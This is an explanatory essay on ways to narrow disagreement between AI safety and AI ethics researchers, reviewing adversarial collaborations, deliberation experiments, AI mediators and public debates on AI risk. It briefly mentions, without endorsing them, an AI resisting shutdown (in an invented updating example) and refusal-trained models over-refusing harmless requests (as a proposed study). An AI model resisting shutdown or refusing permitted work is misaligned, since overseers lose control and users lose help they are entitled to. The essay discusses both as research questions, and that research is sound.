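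Each side got two predictions right, but the speaker's viewpoint had by far the largest effect. The researchers then addressed an objection that favoured the critics: students might simply expect conservative statements to do more harm to vulnerable groups. In a second experiment, they spelled out the possible harm of both kinds of statement. Viewpoint still had a much larger effect, adding 20 points compared with 4 for harm. In a third, they asked students how harmful they personally found each statement. Perceived harm accounted for between 49% and 66% of the effect of viewpoint, and Diehl and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported both sides. The exact share is uncertain because they could randomise the statements but not the students' perceptions of harm.

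If the team had stopped after one experiment, the proponents would have looked like clear winners, but the follow-up experiments fairly tested the critics' explanation.

### Closer beliefs about a question of perception

The clearest recent case of convergence concerns how people judge the make-up of a crowd. People shown a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belong to a minority. Two camps of researchers disagreed about whether the error grows when that group is also a minority where the viewer lives.

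In June 2026 Mellers, Yuan and colleagues described in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* how they had used a large language model to tackle the dispute. The model extracted and organised the camps' competing claims, which helped the team identify the central disagreements. It also generated the first experimental designs, which the researchers refined into two preregistered experiments.

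The experiments varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* had earlier reported that participants overestimated the share of White faces less than that of Black faces when each made up 25% of a display. That difference could come from the participants' surroundings or from something about the faces, and an experiment has to vary both to tell which.

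Participants overestimated how common minority faces were, especially when the same group was a minority in their community. After the two camps saw these results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged, though the paper's summary doesn't include the size of the change. Mellers and colleagues didn't run a comparison without the language model, so nobody knows whether the model made the collaboration faster, fairer or more persuasive.

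This dispute was easy to test because the researchers disagreed about one measurable effect, they could find suitable participants straight away, and no policy or career movement depended on the answer to their narrow question.

### Agreement on the numbers but not on their meaning

Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more rigid thinkers than liberals. Some say they are, others say both sides are equally rigid, and a third group says rigidity is greatest at the two extremes. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together supporters of all three positions in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*.

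They began by listing 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity. Each opponent rated every measure separately, and the team dropped any that even one of them considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence. This may explain part of the long dispute, since researchers using the other 43 measures had been testing things that their opponents didn't accept as rigidity.

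The team then used a survey of about 2,000 people to find balanced pairs of political claims. One pair matched the claim that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents with the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the two main studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of such claims from 0 to 100, read supporting evidence attributed to a source such as a university, and rated the claims again. A moderator who had not led research supporting any of the three positions analysed the data.

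The differences were tiny. In the larger study, liberals moved an average of 14.7 points towards the evidence and conservatives moved 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less than moderates.

All the opponents accepted the size and direction of these effects, but they had deliberately not agreed in advance on how big a difference would matter. They explained that earlier research offered no suitable benchmark and that they wanted to weigh the evidence together. As a result, people who think conservatives are more rigid can still cite a small difference that appeared in both studies, while people who think the two sides are alike can cite how close it is to zero. If the team had set a minimum of, say, five points, the result would have counted against the view that conservatives are more rigid.

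The opponents did agree that psychologists should stop asking which side is more rigid and look for the situations in which politics makes people rigid. This agreement about future research is useful, but it did not resolve the original argument.

### Two theories of consciousness and no verdict

The most ambitious test compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in the broadcast. Supporters of integrated information theory think that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and that the relevant network is probably towards the back of the brain.

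*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) published the rival predictions before the final results appeared. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the experiment. Laboratories with no stake in either theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The laboratories used scanners, magnetic sensors and, in epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

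Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 electrodes there recorded that pattern. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active, and synchronised with each other, as long as the image was visible. Some areas stayed active, but the synchrony didn't last. Each theory failed a test its own supporters had accepted as important.

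Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They published three interpretations, one from the neutral team and one from each set of theorists, and invited readers to weigh the evidence. They had also acknowledged from the start that a failed prediction would not necessarily refute a theory. The experiment tested where and when each theory predicts brain activity, so theorists could revise those details and keep the mathematical or computational core.

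Kahneman had predicted that theorists in these projects would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously, but what happened is less clear-cut. Workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper on measurement in consciousness research. Offering another interpretation doesn't break that promise, especially when the format invited it. Neither side has given up its theory, but the collaboration has led to more joint work. Leading supporters of both theories co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which sets out similar tests in monkeys and mice.

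Critics doubt that adversarial collaboration is an efficient way to choose between theories. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that the field has more than two dozen theories, while each project takes years, costs millions and covers only a few. Theorists can also revise a theory after it fails. Kahneman answered that outsiders can tell whether a theorist is improving a theory or merely protecting it, even if the theorist can't. He therefore thought the method could advance a science without changing any participant's mind.

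A second consortium, which is comparing three theories, has tried to improve the scoring. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, explain that requiring every theory to make a prediction about the same experiment may lead organisers to test claims that are marginal to all the theories. The consortium therefore designs each experiment mainly to test one theory. The other theorists also make predictions and state how confident they are. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a plan to combine all the results using Bayesian statistics, which measure how strongly each result favours one theory over another.

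How strongly a result favours one theorist over another depends on how confidently each predicted it. Suppose one theorist gives a result a 90% chance and a rival gives it 60%. If the result occurs, it favours the first theorist by only 1.5 to one (0.9 ÷ 0.6). If it doesn't occur, its absence favours the rival by four to one (0.4 ÷ 0.1). Theorists who make bold predictions therefore risk more, and those who hedge can't claim much credit for being right.

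### What participants said afterwards

Individual projects can't show how adversarial collaborations usually turn out. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark tried to find every published one. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard from 29, including three arbiters, from 13 of them.

Of the 29 respondents, about 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a complicated answer. Some in the last group said that each theory had held under different conditions. One objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because they had to negotiate the methods, but the most common answer about personal conflict was that there had been none. Nobody rated the research as worse than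 their other work, and 27 said they would take part again, although nine would only in particular circumstances.

No one said the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their mind enough. If scholars judged the results impartially, at least a few should have reported defeat. Isch and colleagues suggest that people whose theories did well may have been more willing to reply, or that participants interpreted mixed results in their own favour. Many results were also truly mixed. One person who had arbitrated several projects had never seen anyone change their mind completely, but thought the evidence so far hadn't justified it.

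A more serious bias is that everyone who replied to the survey had finished a project or nearly finished one. The researchers had found one collaboration that broke down, after which the two sides published separately, and others probably failed without leaving any public trace. The 27 favourable answers therefore show how people feel after a collaboration succeeds, but two opponents can't use them to estimate how likely theirs is to succeed or how unpleasant a failure would be.

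The method's supporters have produced much of the evidence for it. Clark and Tetlock run the University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project, which helped fund the study of political rigidity. They also co-authored that study, the study on faces and the survey. A survey by sceptics of the method would be a useful check, although the supporters' involvement is no reason to reject the findings.

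### Which features seem to help

Participants most often advised choosing a curious and respectful opponent. They also recommended a neutral arbiter, written agreements and a mix of senior and junior researchers.

The only evidence that open-minded opponents help comes from what participants said, and it is hard to separate from the selection problem, since difficult people may never start a project or may abandon it. The evidence for including junior researchers also comes only from participants, who thought junior researchers were less attached to the theories and kept the work moving. Nobody has compared teams with and without them.

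Arbiters described pausing heated meetings and negotiating with each side in separate email threads. One hid the experimental conditions from herself while she analysed the data, so that she couldn't favour anyone. Blind analysis is a sound safeguard whatever the participants think of it, but the claim that arbiters prevent conflict depends on the memories of the people involved, including the arbiters.

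Written agreements have the best support because outsiders can read them and, as with the consciousness theorists' published predictions, compare them with the results. The rigidity study shows the problem with leaving a threshold open. But the consciousness project had detailed criteria for passing and failing and still ended with competing interpretations. People can still disagree about how much a failed prediction matters, even when a written agreement establishes what each side predicted.

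### What AI researchers could borrow

Researchers can run an experiment on face perception now, repeat it with new participants, and show both camps the result. The opponents in the 2023 study of AI risk could agree on cruxes, but they had no joint experiment that could settle their main question, whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

They could test a step in the argument instead, but they would face the same difficulty as the consciousness researchers, because each side could revise a detail and keep its core belief. A safety researcher could accept that today's models lack a dangerous ability and still expect later models to have it. If a model did show the ability in a laboratory, a sceptic could accept the result but doubt that the ability would matter elsewhere.

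Another problem is that adversarial collaboration is slow. The second consciousness consortium formed in late 2020 and was still collecting data when it published its protocol five years later. AI developers replace their models many times in that period. Cotra (2026) argues in *Science and speculation* that scientists use strict rules of evidence so that people with different starting assumptions can agree, but that these rules make science in general slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and she reckons that scientists took about another 80 years to reach a consensus.

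The moral stakes may also discourage opponents from working together. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, an online exchange with Clark, the psychologist Chris Ferguson says that the method seems to work best between people who like each other. He asks why anyone would work with a person they consider "morally wrong" if the result might support the wrong policy. Some ethics researchers could ask the same about a project that lends credibility to fears of extinction, and some safety researchers about one that plays them down. Kahneman met milder resistance when he spent six or seven years writing a paper with Gary Klein, a leading defender of expert intuition. Colleagues on both sides didn't want them to collaborate. The two became close friends and agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition, but their basic outlooks stayed different.

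The safety and ethics camps would do better to start with a narrow question about existing systems, such as whether training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it more likely to refuse harmless requests written in minority dialects. Both camps could list possible measures and drop any that either side rejects. They could then state how confident they are in their predictions and decide how large a difference would matter. A neutral laboratory could run the test within weeks, and the side whose prediction was wrong could propose a follow-up.

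A language model could help organise the claims, as it did in the study of faces, but some ethics researchers may not trust it to be neutral because they criticise the companies that make such models. Each camp should therefore check and correct the model's summary of its position before anyone designs the experiment. The Adversarial Collaboration Project gives awards to pairs of early-career researchers who disagree. A funder could offer similar awards to early-career safety and ethics researchers, and should ask every pair to report what happened, even if they give up.

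## Deliberation experiments and public debates

Adversarial collaborations rarely have a comparison group, so their organisers can't tell which part of the process changed a participant's mind. Other researchers have tested group discussion by giving different groups different rules. Most of their participants were members of the public or volunteer forecasters, and none of the experiments had the safety camp debate the ethics camp. The experiments can still show which features of a discussion tend to change opinions, and sometimes whether the new opinions are more accurate.

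### Anonymous rounds and second estimates

RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect experts' judgements without holding a meeting. Each expert answers the questions privately. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with some of the reasons, and asks for new answers. Experts can change their minds without embarrassment, and nobody knows which answer came from the most senior person.

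Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than the combined answers of people who never interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods.

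Answers usually become more similar from round to round, but not necessarily better. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students the same factual questions five times. Some students saw none of the others' answers, some saw the average and some saw every answer. The last two groups' answers became more similar and the students grew more confident, but their collective answers became no more accurate.

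Some protocols add a conversation between two private estimates. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts research a question, give a first estimate and see the others' estimates without names. They discuss the differences with a facilitator, then privately estimate again. The organiser averages the final answers, so the experts never have to agree. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites studies in which discussion improved experts' calibration, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. Calibration improved even when all the experts had access to the same background material, so the benefit probably didn't come only from sharing facts.

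Schneider and Schramm tested a similar procedure on AI models. Groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then revised their own. Some groups contained models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while others contained three copies of one model. When all three had the same information, the mixed groups' error score fell by about 4%. The groups of copies also had a second attempt but did not improve.

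This suggests that discussion helps when participants reason differently, but the evidence is weak. The improvement was small, and Schneider and Schramm tested each kind of group separately without checking whether the two kinds differed significantly. AI models also have no reputation to protect, unlike researchers.

The best evidence on human teams comes from a forecasting tournament about world politics. A group led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams. *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament* (2014) reported that teamwork and a short training course in probability each made forecasts more accurate. The 2022 tournament on existential risk also used teams, but its forecasts of AI catastrophe barely converged. One likely reason is that forecasters can't get quick feedback on forecasts about 2100.

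### Deliberative polls

Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes deliberative polls, in which randomly selected citizens with different views hold structured discussions and the organisers measure their opinions before and after. Participants usually receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts.

In 2019 more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five political issues at an event called America in One Room. A control group answered the same questions without attending. James Fishkin and colleagues reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer on many policies and became less hostile to each other. The control group makes it unlikely that the news caused these changes. But every participant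 had briefing papers, moderators, experts and time with opponents, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a roughly comparable study, 4,088 Americans each discussed a policy proposal with an AI model. Across 65 proposals, their average change of opinion tended to match the changes in earlier deliberative polls. The polls had also narrowed the gap between the parties, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI conversations did.

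The two results are compatible because everyone can move in the same direction without coming closer together. If support for a policy rises from 80% to 90% among Democrats and from 30% to 40% among Republicans, average support rises by ten points, but the parties are still 50 points apart. Perhaps people need to meet their opponents before the gap will close, but the comparison can't establish this because the polls involved different people, lasted much longer and took place in earlier years.

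The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that people tend to adopt more extreme views after discussing an issue with others who lean the same way. Organisers who let each camp prepare its case separately may therefore widen the disagreement before the first joint session.

### Group statements written by AI

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to write statements that people with different opinions can all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

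Each group of about five considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Everyone privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the most promising statements. Participants rank them and privately criticise the winner, and the system writes new versions for another vote. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never talk to each other.

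Several comparisons helped to separate the parts of this process:

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human mediator | 439 people in 75 groups | People preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time |
| Whether the AI saw the group's criticisms before revising | 245 people in 50 groups | People ranked the statement higher when it had |
| AI statements or only each other's opinions | 372 people in 75 groups saw only opinions | Agreement rose by about eight points with AI statements and did not change with opinions alone |

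Agreement here means the percentage of the group on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five scores 60 if it splits four to one and 20 if it splits three to two. One person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups.

The last comparison matters most for the two camps because it suggests that reading an opponent's opinion does little by itself. But Tessler and colleagues recruited the opinion-only groups separately, so their participants may have differed in other ways. These participants also couldn't reply to each other, and a real exchange might have changed more minds.

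AI may not be necessary either. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus. In rounds where the group preferred the human's statement, opinions converged by a similar amount. This result was exploratory, but it suggests that a capable person could achieve much the same thing by collecting opinions privately and drafting a shared statement.

Some of the convergence came from people in the minority joining the majority. The majority grew in about 30% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. However, the machine gave minority opinions a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, more than the minority's average share of the group, which was 29%.

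Tessler and colleagues also recruited 200 people, representative of the British population, for three weekly sessions. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that opinions across the groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers surveyed people immediately before and after each session, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

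Even when a statement wins high approval, some people may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly, not because they believe everything in it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's more basic objection that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out and express their own views. A shared text can also leave out the most contentious issue, as the 2025 joint statement on AI did.

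### Better conversations without closer views

Later experiments used AI in other ways. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities before a text discussion. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. All participants then joined groups of three to discuss public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance) or police use of live facial recognition, a long-standing concern of the AI ethics camp.

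The chatbot improved the discussions that followed. About 62% of the groups it prepared scored higher for quality than the median control group. Their members tended to justify their opinions more fully and make more effort to find common ground. The benefit came almost entirely from groups with both supporters and opponents of the policy. Answering the questions alone did not detectably improve the discussions and left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

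| Preparation | Changed their answer before the discussion | Average total change of opinion | Narrowing within groups during the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Written questions | 23.0% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.79 | 0.37 |

The last two columns are in points on a seven-point scale, and "narrowing" is how much the distance between a group's two most extreme members shrank. The chatbot led people to reconsider earlier, but it didn't increase the total change in their opinions. Groups that had used it narrowed their differences most during the discussion, though Li and colleagues don't report whether the difference from the other groups was significant.

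The same AI model served as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of another model and had people check 108 messages, which reduces this concern. They collected the last answers at the end of the session, which lasted about half an hour. By then, people in all three conditions reported a similar understanding of their opponents.

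An earlier experiment found a similar split between how people talk and what they believe. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views, but neither changed their position on policy.

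AI facilitation doesn't always help with group decisions either. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of 879 people, groups of three decided how to divide real donations between charities. The larger of its two experiments compared several styles of AI facilitation with no facilitator. Facilitation did not significantly improve agreement within the groups.

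### An evening at Harvard

The experiments so far concerned ordinary political questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides evidence from a public event on AI catastrophe, held at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on the book's argument. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

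About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

Comparing the medians makes the change look larger than it was. The survey offered seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges (40–60% and 60–80%), so any rise in the median had to be at least 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

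People who already knew the subject moved less:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts amounts to only two people, so it could easily be chance. The broader pattern is more convincing, but the organisers asked about earlier exposure only after the event. Someone who had just heard several persuasive new arguments might have concluded that they had known little before, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were.

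Only about an hour passed between the before and after surveys, so outside news can't explain the change in answers. Matching each person's two sets of answers also prevents dropouts from shifting the average.

But Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the talk from that of the conversation, or real persuasion from a wish to please the speaker. Anonymity reduces the pressure to please but doesn't remove it. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study, and nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later.

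The result is weak evidence about people who didn't attend. The audience had chosen to come to an event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already 50% when they arrived. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, although that question didn't ask them to assume that development would proceed largely unimpeded.

Persuading an audience is also different from bringing two sides together. Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to how much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, those who knew more gave lower estimates. The event raised the average estimate but also opened a gap between newcomers and people who knew the arguments, which an organiser looking only at the average would have missed.

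### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a public debate series held mainly in Toronto, hosted a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. (She is not Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots".) Melanie Mitchell argued, among other things, that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present risks, a view many ethics researchers share.

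Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), reports that LeCun and Mitchell won with a swing of three percentage points against the motion, which implies a final vote of about 64% to 36% in favour.

This number is unreliable. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on LessWrong, the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers asked for votes by email. The post gives an early result of 61% to 39%. Nobody has reported how many people voted the second time. If supporters of the motion were less likely to answer the email, the result could have moved by three points without anyone changing their mind.

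Even an accurate count would show only the net change. Six days later, Munk Debates (2023) published a notice that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But a three-point swing could also result from 12% of the audience moving from yes to no and 9% from no to yes, in which case 21% would have changed their minds.

The larger side also had more people to lose, so the three-point swing doesn't show that LeCun and Mitchell argued better. If both teams had been equally persuasive and 9% of each side had switched, the supporters would have lost about six points and gained about three, producing the same swing.

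It's also unclear what people thought they were voting on. One commenter on the LessWrong post noticed that the debaters didn't explain what an existential risk was until partway through. Some people may have voted yes at first because they were worried about AI in general, then switched to no when they learned that the motion was about something much worse, without becoming any less worried.

The vote had no undecided option, unlike the vote at another public debate, on the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence". Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* reports that support there rose from 30% to 59%, while opposition fell from 41% to 30% and the undecided share from 29% to 11%. Much of that swing could have come from people who were undecided when they arrived.

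In both debates, the organisers measured the audience's views but not the speakers'. The vote would not have recorded whether Bengio and LeCun moved closer together or further apart. A debater can also win by making an opponent look foolish, which may make it harder for the two to cooperate later.

### What could carry over to the two camps

Dialogue between safety and ethics researchers is unlikely to change opinions this much. At Harvard, people new to the arguments raised their estimates by an average of 12 points in about an hour. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two groups' median forecasts moved much less in eight weeks. The questions and participants differed, but the contrast is consistent with the weaker response of people at Harvard who already knew the arguments. Safety and ethics researchers know their subjects well and have built careers on their views, so they probably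 resemble the 2023 participants more than a lecture audience.

Private estimates are more likely to be useful, especially for researchers who have publicly warned of extinction or dismissed the risk. Organisers should show participants the reasons as well as the numbers, since people may otherwise move towards the average without learning anything. Some questions should resolve within a year, to check whether the revised forecasts are more accurate.

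Preparation could help too, if both camps are in the same group. Li and colleagues found benefits only where people disagreed, as the two camps always would when they met. If some participants objected to using AI, a human interviewer could ask the chatbot's questions. Preparation would probably make the discussion more thoughtful, but organisers shouldn't promise that it will bring forecasts closer together.

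A mediator who drafts group statements would be more useful for policy questions than for forecasts. For example, both camps could criticise successive drafts of a proposal for independent audits until they reached a text they could accept or found the clause that divided them. If they disagreed about the probability of extinction, a statement that averaged their opinions would only hide the disagreement.

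Some ethics researchers may distrust a mediator built by Google DeepMind. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cautions that some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation. A human mediator trusted by both sides seems safer until someone shows that AI does better with participants like these.

The voting rule could decide the outcome, whoever drafts the statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that designers of AI mediation systems can count everyone equally, give minorities extra weight or consider only the most dissatisfied person. If nine safety researchers and three ethics researchers took part, an equal count could produce a statement that most participants liked but all three ethics researchers rejected. Organisers could avoid this by requiring a majority within each camp, and both camps should agree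 to that rule before they see the first draft.

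## Why understanding the other side need not produce agreement

Fair rules can help safety and ethics researchers understand each other, but people who understand each other perfectly may still disagree. By the end of the 2023 study, each group could describe most of the other's main arguments, yet their forecasts of an AI catastrophe remained far apart. This gap doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, because it may come from different starting assumptions or values, which hearing a good explanation of the other side's case may not change.

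### When rational people have to agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people must give an event the same probability if they have the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge. Their prior is the set of probabilities they hold before seeing their evidence, and their posteriors are the probabilities they give the event afterwards. Common knowledge means that both people know both posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. They may have seen quite different evidence, and they need not show it to each other.

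Suppose two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and the other gets tails. The one who got heads now gives heads a two-thirds chance on the next toss, and the other gives it one third. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. Someone draws one of four cards numbered 1 to 4. Anna learns only whether it is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. They want to know the chance that the card is either 1 or 4. If it is the 1, Anna's answer is one half and Ben's is one third. Each can work out the other's answer, but Ben can't rule out the 3, which would leave Anna unsure of his answer, so he doesn't know whether she knows it.

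Saying the numbers aloud solves the problem. When Ben announces one third, Anna learns that he hasn't seen the 4. If her card were high, she would now know it was the 3, and her number would drop to zero. She repeats one half instead, so Ben learns that the card is low and changes his number to one half too.

Real opponents rarely get this far. A person who tossed the coin four times and got three heads would also say two thirds, so a listener can't tell how much evidence the number is based on. Aumann showed that repeated exchanges would still lead to agreement, but only if both people keep drawing the right conclusions from each other's revisions. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, notes that the proof relies on unstated assumptions, such as common knowledge that both people revise their beliefs by the same rule.

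The common prior is the condition that matters most for the AI dispute. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who have always had the same information must assign the same probabilities. Aumann noted that people who respect each other often "disagree heartily". This might count against Harsanyi's view, but they may also disagree because each suspects the other of biased reasoning. Aumann thought methods such as Delphi make sense for exchanging information, but not if people have "innate" differences in their priors.

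### How the same evidence can leave people far apart

In an invented example, two people consider the claim that advanced AI systems will resist being shut down. One initially gives it a 20% probability and the other 0.1%. They see a series of independent test results and agree that each is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

The correct update multiplies each person's odds by four. The first person's odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%, and the second person's go from 1:999 to 4:999, or 0.4%.

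| Results seen | First person | Second person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% | 49.6 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6% | 78.4 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 6.0% | 88.1 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 50.6% | 49.0 |

Neither person makes a mistake, and each could explain the other's reasoning exactly. With enough evidence they would agree, but the gap between them first grows to more than four times its original size. An organiser who measured the gap after two results would conclude that the discussion had backfired. Agreement would take longer with real test results, which are rarely independent because they often come from similar models.

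Priors usually have sources that people can discuss. In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues traced the two groups' starting points to different views about evidence, and the latest test result alone can't settle that kind of difference.

### Deep disagreement

Some philosophers think argument cannot resolve certain disputes. Robert Fogelin argued this in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005), first published in 1985. Ordinary arguments depend on shared assumptions, including how to settle the question. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up. A deep disagreement comes from a clash between underlying principles, so two people can be unbiased, consistent and precise and still disagree.

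Fogelin calls a disagreement deep if it survives agreement on the facts, not just because people are angry or stubborn. In his example of racial quotas, one side thinks only individuals can have moral claims, so a quota is unfair to anyone disadvantaged because of a wrong they didn't commit. The other side thinks a group can have a claim against another group. They could agree on all the history and statistics without settling this. Fogelin saw no rational way to decide between them.

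The example resembles part of the AI dispute. Many ethics researchers ask how a system affects a group with a history of unjust treatment, but someone who adds up harm to individuals may see no reason to count that history separately.

In *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* (1986), Andrew Lugg replied to Fogelin that shared assumptions needn't exist before a debate, because debate often produces them. People can expose hidden weaknesses in each other's positions, revise their own, and negotiate a position both can accept for a while. This is plausible over years or decades but unlikely in a two-day workshop.

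Richard Feldman offered a different reply in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*. Suppose two people disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and two equally good encyclopedias give different answers. Both people should suspend judgement, which ends their disagreement even though they haven't learned who won. Feldman thinks the same can happen with moral principles when the evidence favours neither side.

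*Deep Disagreements and Rational Resolution* (2021) examines a related view, that people should give the opinion of an equally capable and informed opponent as much weight as their own. If so, even deep disagreements between such people can be resolved rationally, for instance by suspending judgement. But many safety and ethics researchers don't regard each other as equally well placed to judge, and who counts as an expert is part of their dispute. Suspending judgement also works better for beliefs than for decisions. A foundation that is unsure whether groups have moral claims must still decide which grants to pay, even if it decides to pay none.

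### How to tell a deep dispute from one that lacks evidence

In *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, Melchior (2023) suggests telling the difference by asking whether there is a method both sides would accept as a proper way to answer the question. His example is a dispute over the age of the Earth between a scientist and a creationist who trusts only the Bible. They could resolve it if the creationist accepted one geological method, or if both trusted a religious leader who was also a geologist.

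Sometimes both sides accept a method for settling their dispute but can't use it yet, for example because nobody can perform the decisive experiment. They lack evidence, but their dispute isn't deep. If someone accepts a method and then ignores its result, Melchior treats that person as stubborn, which is a separate problem.

Organisers could ask each side, separately and in advance, which methods it would accept and what it would conclude from each possible result. Matching answers would suggest that the two sides disagree because they lack evidence. If they had no accepted method in common, evidence probably couldn't settle the dispute, at least until someone changed their mind about methods.

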